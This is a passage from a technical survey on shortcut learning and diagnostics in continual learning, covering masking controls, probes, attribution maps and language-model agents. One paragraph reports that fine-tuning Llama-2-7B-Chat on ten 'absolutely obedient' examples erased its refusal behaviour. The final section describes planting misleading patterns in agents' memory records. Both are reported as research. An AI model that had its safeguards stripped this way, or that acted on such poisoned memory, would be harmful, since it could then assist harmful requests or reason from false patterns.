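The patch identifies the pair, so it can help only with the first share. If DER++ used the patch perfectly, the first share was 1 and the second was 0.601. With the black square, the first share can't exceed 1, so the second must have been at least 0.676. The magenta patch would then have made DER++ worse at telling the two superclasses apart, perhaps because its brightness disturbed the features DER++ extracted from the rest of the picture. Alternatively, DER++ assigned many patched pictures to superclasses that had never carried a patch. Counting the wrong answers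 by superclass would show which happened.

Gu and Shi recommend three better controls for cases where the cue is unknown: masks on unaffected classes, masks of equal size in random places, and masks in other colours. These controls are just as necessary for the known magenta patch, but Gu and Shi's summary table contains no masked results for the unpatched superclasses. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) compares masks over suspected shortcuts with masks in random places, and finds that on a fine grid the random masks sometimes reduce accuracy severely. A drop in accuracy under a mask is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on the cue, unless a random mask of the same kind causes a smaller drop.

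Several techniques make a mask less conspicuous. Jain and colleagues used vision transformers, which divide a picture into tiles, and left out the tiles they wanted to mask. These networks mostly kept their original answers. Training a ResNet on images with randomly blacked-out squares reduced the bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) lists further options, such as averaging the model's output over plausible replacements or having a second model fill in realistic content, but describes many of them as too resource-intensive for large pretrained models.

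An artificial cue requires none of this. The experimenters added the magenta patch to existing photographs, so they could test every model on the originals, as Lesort did in his experiment with coloured squares.

### A cue that solves only half the problem

Both patched superclasses carried the same magenta patch, so a network that relied only on the patch would have to guess between them and would score about 50 per cent on patched pictures. To do better, it had to learn something about the objects.

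The magenta patch leaves many training errors, which continue to push the network towards useful features. The experiment is therefore a less severe test than ConCon, where each task's cue alone removes every training error.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, ran a harsher version. They laid a faint texture over CIFAR-10 photographs, with a different texture for each of the ten classes. In early training, the texture matched the class with a probability p. In a later phase it became a strong cue. The experimenters then tested the networks on pictures whose texture belonged to the wrong class:

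| Reliability of the texture in early training | Correct before the later phase | Correct after 1 epoch of it | Correct after 48 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent (chance) | 0.305 | 0.047 | 0.000 |
| 75 per cent | 0.088 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 100 per cent | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

These figures are averages for a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18. Early training in which the texture was useless protected the networks at first, but one epoch with the strong cue removed most of that protection. After 48 epochs, every network followed the texture every time.

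Gu and Shi's networks kept their advantage on masked pictures through a second phase of about the same length. The difference between the cues may explain the contrast, since Park and colleagues' textures identified every class. If so, a positive result for continual learners with the magenta patch is weak evidence of how they would perform with a cue that solves the whole task. A small change to the experiment, giving each patched superclass its own colour, would show whether the positive result still holds.

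### Weaknesses in the speed measure

Adaptation Delay (AD) depends on an accuracy threshold, and Gu and Shi's value of 0.6 is close to the models' final accuracies. The baseline ended at 0.628 and four of the continual learners between 0.600 and 0.606. Learning curves are nearly flat at that stage, so small fluctuations in accuracy can change AD substantially. If accuracy is rising by half a point per epoch, a chance fluctuation of one point moves the crossing by two epochs. Gu and Shi smooth the curves and report how AD changes with the settings, which helps, although at some settings accuracy did not cross the threshold within the 50 epochs.

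A model that never reaches the threshold has no AD, as happened with DGR. This is a weakness in an index of rigidity, because models too rigid to learn the new task are the most important ones to measure.

Like other scores based on learning curves, even a reliable adaptation delay (AD) can't show whether a network learned quickly because it used a cue or because it had a good starting point. Measuring the delay on pictures with the cue masked as well would help to separate the two. Using the area under the learning curve, as Wołczyk and colleagues do, would remove the need for a threshold.

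### Models that the patterns misjudge

A model can learn quickly, end up more accurate than the baseline and ignore the cue completely, and neither of the two patterns covers this case. Each hypothetical model below reached the threshold before its baseline. The last model has its own baseline, and the others are compared with Gu and Shi's.

| Model | Cue visible / masked | Baseline | PD | SFR_rel | Pattern |
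|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and indifferent to the cue | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.628 / 0.608 | −0.122 | −0.020 | None |
| Dependent on the cue, slightly less accurate | 0.62 / 0.30 | 0.628 / 0.608 | +0.008 | +0.300 | None |
| As dependent on the cue as its baseline | 0.95 / 0.50 | 0.95 / 0.50 | 0 | 0 | None |

The first model is what engineers want, but it does not fit the benign pattern, which requires a positive deficit. The second model loses more than half its accuracy without the cue, but it does not trigger the warning because it finished 0.8 points behind the baseline.

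The third model goes undetected because SFR_rel measures only extra reliance. If every network relies equally on an easy cue, the subtraction removes that reliance from the score. This would have happened with the disjoint ConCon images, where even joint training failed. The index can show whether earlier training made reliance worse, but judging whether a model is safe to use also requires that model's own Δ.

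The index's name also doesn't match its warning. Rigidity suggests slow or incomplete learning, but the warning pattern describes a fast, accurate model that relies on a cue. DGR, which Gu and Shi call rigid, couldn't have set off the warning because it learned the patched superclasses very poorly, with a deficit of 0.247.

The defects in the patterns are easy to repair, because they come from turning three numbers into a label. The four accuracies behind PD and SFR_rel already separate all of these cases. However, SFR_rel, like BWT, can hide gains and losses that cancel out. Cue-flipping tests that follow individual pictures would detect the losses.

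### Does an early shortcut block later learning?

In the water-jug experiment, people practised the method that later misled them. Gu and Shi's networks first saw the magenta patch in the second phase, so they could not have learned to rely on it earlier. The experiment therefore tests whether earlier learning makes a network more vulnerable to a new cue, but not whether an old cue stops it from learning something better, which is the danger that "shortcut-induced rigidity" describes.

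The benign result is not surprising, since the first phase did not include the patch. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) compares two ResNet-18s trained to distinguish cats from dogs when the animals' colours also predicted the answer. The network that started from random weights relied on colour, while the one pretrained on ImageNet relied more on the animals. ImageNet contains cats and dogs, so this pretraining was unusually relevant to the task. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that features learned from clean data make networks more robust against shortcuts, but also raise the error rate when the cue fits every example. Similarly, Gu and Shi's continual learners were more accurate when the patch was masked and slightly less accurate when it was visible.

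Park and colleagues come closer to the question with an experiment on handwritten digits in which the texture cue was present from the beginning. They pretrained small networks on textured digits, then trained them for one epoch on digits with a strong texture cue. When the early textures had indicated the correct digit 25 per cent of the time, a convolutional network later recognised 63.3 per cent of digits with a misleading texture. This fell to 12.5 per cent when the early textures had been correct 75 per cent of the time, and to 3.2 per cent when they had always been correct. A small attention-based network fell from 95.4 to 48.0 per cent between the mildest and the strongest of these conditions. Early reliance on texture therefore carried over. But the later training data also rewarded using texture, so there was little pressure on the networks to change, and the result doesn't show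 that they couldn't have.

*Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* provides more direct evidence, using logic puzzles instead of pictures. Each puzzle is a shuffled chain of statements, each defining a new symbol by applying an operation to the previous symbol in the chain. To find the value of the last symbol, a model should work through the chain step by step. The experimenters compared BERT, a standard language network, with ALBERT, a version that uses the same weights in every layer.

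BERT and ALBERT were both trained on chains of four symbols and solved these perfectly in the first set of puzzles. On the fifth and sixth symbols of longer chains, BERT performed at chance level while ALBERT did well. The later layers of a smaller BERT concentrated attention on one item in the first statement, which suggests that it had found a shortcut instead of following the chain. A small ALBERT mostly attended to the preceding statement, as a step-by-step method would require. BERT's pattern persisted after training on a second set of puzzles, though a little more weakly.

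The decisive comparison used puzzles that combined several sets. The experimenters started the small models on a single set and gradually added chains that mixed it with others, until the models were training on the full task. ALBERT ended up about as accurate as an ALBERT trained on the full task from the start, which scored 85 per cent on the fifth symbol. BERT remained less accurate than a BERT trained on the full task from the start, apparently because its early solution had become entrenched.

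This resembles the cumulative training result on ConCon, and a warm-start penalty could again explain it instead. ALBERT also continued from old weights and had no comparable loss, which counts against a penalty that affects all networks equally but doesn't rule out one that affects BERT's architecture more. The evidence for the shortcut is also indirect, because nobody altered the attention pattern to see whether BERT's answers depended on it.

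A theoretical result suggests how such entrenchment might arise. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a network that must learn whether two inputs differ, which neither input reveals alone, while an easier misleading feature is also available. The misleading feature competes with the true one during training and eventually suppresses it, and when the misleading correlation is as strong as possible, the misleading feature always dominates. The analysis covers a single dataset, so applying it to a sequence of tasks is an extrapolation. If the same thing happens there, a network could reach its second task with little of the true feature left. Retraining only the last layer, as in the balanced sampling method of Lee and colleagues, would then have little of that feature to use.

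Extending Gu and Shi's design could test this. Half the continual learners would train with the patch in both phases and the other half only in the second. All would be tested on unaltered photographs. The old cue should still work for most second-phase pictures in some runs and fail badly in others. Sheridan and Reingold's study of chess players gives a reason to expect these runs to differ. When a familiar move was decent but not the best, 8 of 17 experts and 8 of 17 novices chose it. When it was a blunder, every expert avoided it.

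## Probing representations and looking for unknown cues

Engineers must suspect that a network relies on a patch or a car's paint before they can test for it by masking the patch or repainting the car. If they have no particular cue in mind, they can examine what the network's internal features can support, or search the photographs for whatever the network responds to.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a new output layer that engineers train to find out what a network's features contain. To probe the street classifier for January's task at the end of the year, they take four steps:

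1. They freeze the layers that produce the features.
2. They run January's labelled training photographs through the network and record the features.
3. They train a new linear classifier on these features.
4. They measure its accuracy on January's test photographs.

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, define representation forgetting on task j as the difference between two probes:

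$$P_j(\theta_j)-P_j(\theta_T)$$

P_j(θ) is the accuracy on task j of a new probe fitted to a network with weights θ. The weights are θ_j just after task j and θ_T at the end of training. Suppose later training only changed the order of the features. The original output layer would apply its weights to the wrong features and fail, but a new probe would be as accurate as before.

Davari and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks of ten classes, in the task-incremental setting. The table shows accuracy on the first task:

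| Method | Just after task 1 | After ten tasks, original output layer | After ten tasks, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 82.2 | 20.8 | 64.8 |
| LwF | 82.1 | 36.2 | 70.1 |
| Replay, 5 pictures per class | 82.7 | 52.1 | 74.2 |
| Replay, 20 pictures per class | 82.4 | 61.3 | 76.0 |

The fine-tuned network lost 61 points of accuracy when tested with its original output layer, and the probe recovered 44 of them. Replay with 20 pictures per class beat fine-tuning by about 40 points on the ordinary test but by only 11 with probes. Quadrupling the width of the fine-tuned network raised its probe accuracy from 64.8 to 70.5 per cent, but its ordinary test accuracy only from 20.8 to 21.2 per cent.

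The damage was mostly in the later layers. In a two-task experiment on CIFAR-10, probe accuracy on the first task fell from 85.8 to 80.1 per cent in the last block of a ResNet, but rose by about one point in the first two blocks.

These results suggest a simple repair. Davari and colleagues fine-tuned a network with contrastive learning, then used a nearest-mean classifier with five stored examples per class. Average accuracy was 53.9 per cent, even though the stored examples were not used to train the network. Replay with the same number of stored examples reached 54.8 per cent.

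A probe gets extra training on the old task, so its score should be compared with another probe's. When the network saw each picture only once, fine-tuning scored 18.6 per cent just after task 1, and a probe at the end scored 39.8 per cent. The higher score does not mean the features for task 1 had improved.

### What later probing studies found

A high final probe score may also rest on features that the network never learned from the old task. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) cites a study that compared probe accuracy before and after training on a task, and found that representations do forget. One way to use such measurements is to calculate how much of the gain survives:

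$$\text{share of gain kept}=\frac{P_{\text{end}}-P_{\text{before}}}{P_{\text{after}}-P_{\text{before}}}$$

If probes for January score 70 per cent before January's training, 90 just after it and 75 at the end of the year, the network has kept a quarter of the gain. Dividing 75 by 90 would give a much higher figure, 83 per cent, because it ignores the score before training.

*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) uses the kind of ratio that makes retention look higher. After training on later tasks, a ResNet-18's accuracy on its first task fell to zero, while probe accuracy fell from 61.6 to 46.8 per cent, which the paper describes as 76 per cent retention. But before the later training, a probe on the network's first block had scored 64.5 per cent, higher than a probe on the last block. Much of the probe's accuracy may therefore come from simple image features that training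 on almost any photographs would produce. Probing an untrained network would give a useful baseline.

Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, tested whether old information had disappeared or only moved. They fitted a linear map from a network's later features for old pictures back to its earlier features, then applied a probe trained on the earlier features. The map restored most of the lost accuracy. With LwF, the restored accuracy stayed nearly constant over ten tasks, but with fine-tuning and DER++ the recovery weakened as more tasks followed.

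Filus and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the features as a longer list of mostly inactive units. Each unit tends to respond to a recognisable pattern, such as fur or red objects. LwF and EWC kept these patterns easier to detect than DER++ did, even though DER++ had the best overall accuracy on the ten tasks. They found no pattern that had become undetectable, but they counted a pattern as undetectable only if its F1 score was exactly zero, and a detector that always outputs "present" scores above zero. The method also counts a unit that responds to red paint as retained knowledge, just as it counts one that responds to wheels.

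*Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) trains a single probe on data from every task, so the result does not depend on an output layer that shifts during training. For the street classifier, such a probe would have to separate January's cars from February's buses.

### Few-shot probes

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) use probes to measure forward transfer in *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?* They object to measuring it by accuracy after training on the new task, because methods such as EWC restrict that training to protect old tasks. A low score could reflect the restriction even if the earlier features were an excellent starting point.

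Just before each new task, they freeze the features and draw k labelled examples of each new class, for instance five. They train a temporary linear classifier on these examples, test it on the new task, and discard it. Normal training then continues with all the data. Their score averages the results:

$$\text{FWT}^{k}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}P^{k}_{j+1}(\theta_j)$$

P^k is the accuracy of a probe trained on k examples per class. The formula subtracts no baseline, so P^k needs to be compared with the accuracy of the same probe on an untrained or initial network.

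The team trained ResNet-50s on sequences of 5 to 100 tasks. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, the methods that started from random weights all averaged 81.0 to 82.4 per cent accuracy on each task just after learning it, so this measure hardly distinguished them. But average forgetting ranged from 3 to 26 points, and methods that forgot less had better few-shot accuracy. The rank correlation between retention and few-shot accuracy was 0.92 with five examples per class, and 0.85 on ImageNet split into 100 tasks. On a version of CIFAR-100 in which every task contained one class from each of 20 families, it was only 0.30, too weak to distinguish from zero.

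This does not show that remembering more causes better transfer. The two methods that usually forgot least could reuse all the earlier data, which may have improved both scores. EWC stores no old images and showed the same tendency, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on CIFAR-10.

Chen and colleagues accept that retention would be harmful if tasks were negatively related, but say that such tasks are very rare in their experience. Tasks would be negatively related if, for example, red meant "car" in January and "bike" in February.

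### When the probe itself uses the cue

A probe learns from labelled photographs, so it can learn a cue from them. If January's cars are red and its bikes white, a probe may separate them by colour and report excellent features. To check, the engineers can repaint some of the photographs so that both colours are equally common among cars and bikes. The results below are invented:

| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Shape learner | Colour learner | Untrained network |
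|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | Ordinary photographs | 95 | 95 | 85 |
| Ordinary photographs | Repainted photographs | 88 | 52 | 50 |
| Repainted photographs | Repainted photographs | 93 | 70 | 65 |

In the second row, the colour learner's probe fails because it relies on colour, but the learner's features might still encode shape. The third row tests this by balancing the colours so that colour is useless to the probe. The colour learner's features then score only 5 points higher than an untrained network's. Balancing the colours is better than making everything grey because the network still receives inputs like those it was trained on.

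The same balancing lets few-shot probes measure transfer that does not depend on colour, with the untrained network as the baseline.

One dataset in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) consists of artificial pictures of a small square. The label depends on the square's brightness, but the background's brightness also agrees with the label 98 per cent of the time. A ResNet-18 scored 97.5 per cent on validation pictures with this pattern but 51.1 per cent on a balanced test set.

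Delzer and Bender then applied deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the output layer on balanced data and so resembles a balanced probe. Accuracy rose to just 52.1 per cent. The features may still have encoded the square's brightness, because the 32 balanced pictures came from the network's own training set and it already classified them perfectly, so retraining had almost no error to correct. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, where the cue was the follicle's size, retraining on 372 balanced pictures raised average accuracy across groups from 72.5 to 82.7 per cent. A balanced probe should therefore start with a new output layer and use pictures that the network has not trained on.

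Even a good balanced probe shows only what the features could support. The deployed classifier has its own output layer, which may ignore shape.

### Masks, maps and replacements

An occlusion map looks for suspects by trial and error. The engineers cover a small square of a photograph, record how much the score for the original answer falls, move the square and repeat:

$$M(u)=f_y(x)-f_y(x^{(u)})$$

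Here f_y is the score for answer y, x is the photograph, and x^(u) is the same photograph with position u covered. If the highest values for trams keep appearing in the bottom left corner, the engineers should look at what is there.

Attribution methods avoid running the network once for every position. The simplest calculates how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Layer-wise relevance propagation instead divides the final score among the units of the previous layer, in proportion to what each contributed, and continues back to the pixels:

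$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

R is a unit's share of the score, and z_ij is unit i's contribution to unit j. Each unit's share is divided in proportion to these contributions, so if two units contribute 3 and 1 to a unit whose share is 8, they receive 6 and 2. Engineers can then delete the area with the largest values of R and measure the effect on accuracy.

As with the magenta patch, a drop in accuracy needs controls. Suppose that covering the bottom left corner lowers accuracy on trams by 20 points, while random masks of the same area lower it by 6. On buses, which the engineers use as an unaffected class, the corner mask costs 5 points and random masks cost 4. If D is the drop in accuracy, the excess is

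$$(D_{\text{corner}}-D_{\text{random}})_{\text{trams}}-(D_{\text{corner}}-D_{\text{random}})_{\text{buses}}=(20-6)-(5-4)=13$$

The random masks control for the damage that any mask of that size does, and the bus photographs control for anything about the corner that matters in general. The engineers can then repeat the test with other fills. For ambiguous cases, *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* also suggests moving the cue to another place. A search through hundreds of positions will turn up some large drops by chance, so the engineers should confirm the result on new photographs.

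Masks work poorly for cues that fill the picture, such as a background or a colour tint. The engineers can instead cut out each vehicle and paste it onto another background. Pasting leaves visible edges, so the right comparison is between two pasted versions:

$$\text{background gap}=A_{\text{same-class background}}-A_{\text{other-class background}}$$

If the model correctly classifies 88 per cent of trams pasted onto other tram scenes and 60 per cent of trams pasted onto bus scenes, the gap is 28 points. Both sets of images have pasted edges, so the edges probably don't explain the gap. Some of it may be legitimate, since rails are real evidence of a tram. The engineers can test colour in a similar way, by swapping paint colours within a class and between classes.

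### Tests with a hidden cue

Demonstrations of attribution maps often start with a cue that the researchers already know. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the harder case of an unknown cue. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. They counted a model as defective if it switched more than 85 per cent of the pictures it had placed in other classes to the cue's class when the cue was added. For normal models, the figure was below 10 per cent for every cue.

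For attribution maps, they reported image similarity instead of hit rates. The score is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table compares each map of a tagged picture with an ideal map that marks only the tag:

| Pictures and attribution method | Defective model | Normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hand X-rays, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
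| Dogs, gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs, guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost as much when the model didn't rely on it as when it did. For dogs, the gradient maps highlighted the tag slightly more in the normal model. A bright spot on a map is therefore a reason to test that region, but only weak evidence of reliance by itself. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blur.

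Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among participants who had not heard about possible cues, the median rating for the defective model was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three types tested. People who saw explanations were more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. One type of explanation, which lists the most influential training pictures, also lowered the normal model's rating from 4 to 3.

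The only median below 3 came from participants who knew about the possible cues and used concept activation. This method measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with examples, so it can't test for a cue that nobody has thought of. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more optimistic view of whether some explanations can reveal unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task.

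### Searching through many maps at once

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) computes an attribution map for every picture in a dataset and groups similar maps. A person then works out what each group has in common. Pictures that a network classifies by their watermark should end up in a different group from those it classifies by a smile.

Delzer and Bender used SpRAy on five kinds of picture. Four of the datasets had 1,000 pictures each, with a cue that was wrong for only 10 pictures in each class. The published group sizes and label accuracies allow a calculation of how many of these exceptions SpRAy found:

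| Task and cue | Exceptions | Found | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 20 | 19 | 2 |
| Smiling; opacity of a watermark | 20 | 13 | 29 |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour tint (cancer pictures only) | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Maturity of follicles; size | 239 | 162 | 75 |
| Blond hair; gender | 20 | No usable groups | n/a |

Delzer and Bender knew which cue they were looking for, so these figures are probably better than a search without that knowledge would achieve. Automatic grouping almost never worked, and they had to draw most of the groups by hand after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who did not know about the cue could have got the same results.

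SpRAy also grouped some tissue pictures by a black bar, and some faces by background colour. The bar appeared only in pictures of healthy tissue, so it may have been a real cue that nobody had planted, though Delzer and Bender describe these groups as distractions from the planted cue. They could easily have tested the bar by covering it and measuring accuracy.

Counterfactual images are another way to search for unknown cues. A generative model changes a picture just enough to alter the classifier's answer, and a person judges whether the picture's true class has also changed. For example, if a smile classifier changes its answer when a face gets a bolder watermark instead of a smile, it is using the watermark as a cue. The feedback accuracy is the share of altered pictures whose true class the person judges to have changed. A low value suggests that the classifier relies on cues, even if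 no one has identified them yet.

Delzer and Bender also used counterfactual images to correct classifiers. They added the failed changes to the training data with their original labels, which raised accuracy on the squares from 51.1 to 94.5 per cent but left it at 75.4 per cent on one of the tissue datasets. They used a second network, trained on balanced data, in place of a human judge, who would have had to make 4,000 judgements (four changes for each of 1,000 pictures).

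These searches all examined classifiers trained on a single dataset. In continual learning, a local cue may hold for every example in its own task, so SpRAy might put all of January's maps in one group. A person might still notice that the maps all highlight paint. Searching stored photographs from several months would provide more contrast.

### The diagnostics compared

| Diagnostic | What it needs in advance | What it can detect | How it fails |
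|---|---|---|---|
| Unconfounded or cue-removed test set | A named cue and suitable pictures | Loss of accuracy without the cue | Misses other cues |
| Bias-flipped misclassification rate (BMR) | A cue that can be changed alone | Individual answers that depend on the cue | Looks good for a model that gives one answer to everything |
| Accuracy gap between groups (DCA) | Group labels | Unequal accuracy linked to a cue | Groups may differ in difficulty |
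| Accuracy within the old task | Task labels | Confusion with new classes | Does not identify the features in use |
| Near-future accuracy | A suitable time shift | Gains from repeated labels | Can discard real adaptation or leave longer patterns |
| Einstellung Rigidity Index | A cue that can be masked and a from-scratch baseline | Extra reliance after earlier training | Misses reliance that the baseline shares |
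| Linear probe | Labelled pictures from the old task | Information that the output layer no longer uses | Can use a cue or features from other tasks |
| Few-shot probe | A few labelled new pictures | Features that help with a new task | Can count a recurring cue as transfer |
| Balanced probe | A named cue and new balanced pictures | Useful features beyond the cue | Does not show which features the model uses |
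| Occlusion or attribution map with deletion | Control masks and several fills | Cues confined to one place | Highlights unused regions; misses blur |
| Replaced backgrounds or colours | A way to separate object and surroundings | Cues spread across the picture | Editing leaves traces; some context is legitimate |
| Grouped attribution maps (SpRAy) | Many pictures and a person to interpret the groups | Simple cues with visible exceptions | Struggles with complex cues and rare exceptions |
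| Counterfactual images | A generative model and a reliable judge | Changes that wrongly alter the answer | Costly; depends on the generator and the judge |

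## Language models and agents that learn over time

Most of the networks described so far were small image classifiers, many of them trained from random weights. Today's language models have already learned from a vast amount of text before anyone updates them, and can often attempt a new task without training on it. Experiments with ResNet-18 can suggest what to test in these models, but they can't predict the results.

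Language models learn over time in two main ways. One is repeated fine-tuning, which changes the weights. The other is a written memory. An agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools such as a browser or a code editor, keeps notes on its past attempts and reads some of them before later tasks, while its weights stay fixed. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers both with one update rule:

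$$(\theta_{n+1},s_{n+1})=U_n(\theta_n,s_n,e_n)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, s for whatever the agent stores outside them, and e for new experience. Fine-tuning changes θ, and writing a memory changes s.

Suppose the city also uses a language model to diagnose faults in its street cameras. In fine-tuning, the cue might be a prompt template. If every training question about lenses begins with "Inspect" and every question about wiring begins with "Check", the model can choose a diagnosis from the first word. A model may also score higher simply because it has learned to reply with a single letter, the format used in the answer key.

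An agent's written memory may include a cue that was only a coincidence. For example, the agent might note that it switched a camera to night mode, restarted it and got the picture back, when only the restart mattered. Engineers can test whether the agent relies on this cue by deleting the words about night mode and running the same task again, which is easier than testing a cue stored in the model's weights.

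### Lost performance that returns quickly

A change in how a model answers can look like a loss of knowledge. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, call this spurious forgetting. Here "spurious" describes the forgetting, not a feature of the data.

The experiment used invented biographies so that the model could not have seen the facts elsewhere. A randomly initialized language model was first trained on statements about 100,000 fictional people, covering six attributes such as birthday and employer. It was then trained to answer questions about the same people (task 0), and then about 20,000 new people (task 1). Task 0 therefore taught the model a way of answering but no new facts, while task 1 required it to learn both.

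Accuracy on task 0 fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent within the first 150 steps of task 1. To find out whether the model had also lost the facts, the team took copies of it, fine-tuned them for one pass on questions about half of the original people, and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was nearly 100 per cent for copies taken during those 150 steps and 96 per cent for copies taken at the end of task 1. The recovery training contained no answers about the people in the test, so the model must have kept those facts.

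This test is much like a probe, except that it retrains the whole model instead of training a new output layer. Backward transfer would be about −89 points here, even though nearly all the facts were recoverable.

The weights suggest how this happened. The first 150 steps of task 1 changed them in nearly the same directions as task 0 had, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that these steps mostly undid what task 0 had taught. Later steps went in quite different directions, especially in the layers nearest the input. The team therefore tried freezing those layers:

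| Method | Final accuracy on task 0 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 11.2 |
| EWC | 13.5 |
| Freezing the bottom seven layers, with early stopping | 44.2 |
| Replay of 20 per cent of the old data | 76.9 |
| Replay of 50 per cent of the old data | 80.6 |

Accuracy on task 1 was above 99 per cent in every row. Replaying half the old data during task 1 helped task 0 less than a single pass through half the old data afterwards, but that later pass may have disturbed the answers to task 1.

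The team found a similar pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on ten examples that presented the model as absolutely obedient lowered its safety score from 100 per cent to 0, and fine-tuning on ten refusals restored it to about 99. This is weaker evidence that the original training survived, because ten examples might also be enough to teach a new habit of refusing. That explanation can't apply to the biographies, since nobody can work out one fictional person's birthday from another's.

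*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that the link between task and knowledge is usually only a few tokens deep (a token is a word or part of a word). If so, a model may get a question wrong that it could have answered, because it started its answer the wrong way. Engineers could check this by supplying the first few words of a correctly formatted answer and letting the model finish it.

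### Gains that depend on the wording

If a change of format can hide knowledge, learning a format can also produce an apparent gain. The obvious check is to reword the questions. Evidence of this kind is scarce for language models that learn in sequence, but Zheng and colleagues include some in an experiment on knowledge editing, which inserts new facts into a model. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ten sets of facts in turn. The "efficacy" score measures success on the edited facts, and the "paraphrase" score measures it on reworded questions. In the last three rows, they froze layers after the first set:

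| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 62.5 | 58.2 | 4.2 |
| Bottom layer frozen | 70.9 | 64.2 | 6.7 |
| Bottom two layers frozen | 70.7 | 68.6 | 2.1 |
| Bottom three layers frozen | 56.3 | 42.0 | 14.3 |

The second and third methods score equally well on the original questions, but one loses three times as much as the other when the questions are reworded. In the first three rows, most of what the model learned survived rewording, so it had not simply memorised the wording. But the experiment did not include a model trained only on the later facts, so it can't show whether earlier training helped with them. It is still unknown whether forward transfer in language models survives rewording.

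In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) removed cues from pictures, but studied a single round of fine-tuning rather than a sequence. They began with questions about photographs that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, apparently because of a misleading object or setting, such as an umbrella on a sunny day. For each question, they generated ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 questions on which at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower with the feature than without it.

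Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that accepts pictures, on the generated pictures raised its accuracy on unseen misleading features from 35.2 to 78.4 per cent, but its overall performance fell by 14 per cent. The team suggests that the model learned to pay more attention to the whole scene and stopped using shortcuts that usually help. Or it may have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, since every training picture contained a distraction. That rule would be a new cue, and it would also work badly on ordinary pictures.

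### Coincidences written into memory

*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) tests whether agents follow misleading patterns in their notes. It starts with records of agents doing household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (ScienceWorld) and online shopping (WebShop), and with long conversations (LoCoMo). For each dataset, the researchers drew a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The variables include each query, memory state, piece of reasoning and action, along with background facts such as the type of task. The researchers excluded arrows that run backwards in time and used statistical tests to help decide which of the others to keep.

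The researchers then looked for pairs of variables that were correlated even though no chain of arrows led from one to the other. They sorted these pairs into three types:

- In explicit confounding, a recorded third variable causes both. Agents that have to cool something tend to visit the fridge first and also tend to succeed, so an early visit to the fridge becomes associated with success.
- In unmeasured confounding, nobody recorded the common cause. A well-designed agent may explore a room in a spiral and also succeed more often, but its notes do not mention how well designed it is.
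- In collider bias, the correlation comes from the rule for what to store. Suppose the camera agent saves a note if a repair succeeded or if the camera was an unusual model. All the saved notes about ordinary cameras then describe successes, so unusual cameras look harder to repair even if they aren't.

To confirm the first type, the researchers checked whether the correlation disappeared once they accounted for the common cause. For continuous variables they used the partial correlation:

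$$r_{\text{partial}}=\frac{r_{ab}-r_{ac}\,r_{bc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ac}^2)(1-r_{bc}^2)}}$$

Here r_ab is the ordinary correlation between the two variables, and r_ac and r_bc are their correlations with the common cause. In the fridge example, accounting for the type of task reduced the correlation from 0.62 to 0.03. The formula gives this result if, for example, both variables have a correlation of 0.78 with the common cause. The researchers also edited or replayed the records with the common cause held fixed, and kept a pair only if both checks agreed. For unmeasured causes they used a stand-in variable, which makes that category less certain.

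This produced 21,972 validated pairs, nearly half of them from WebShop. The WebShop pairs come from only 81 shopping sessions, an average of 130 pairs per session, so the total overstates the variety of situations. The researchers inserted the patterns into the agents' memory records and left the tasks themselves unchanged. About 40 per cent of the test questions came in the middle of a task and the rest at the end. One question, for example, was whether a task would succeed given that the agent visited the fridge first.

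The next table shows the ALFWorld results for Qwen3.6-27B with four memory systems. The last three columns give the "spurious reasoning ratio", which measures how often the agent's reasoning followed the planted pattern.

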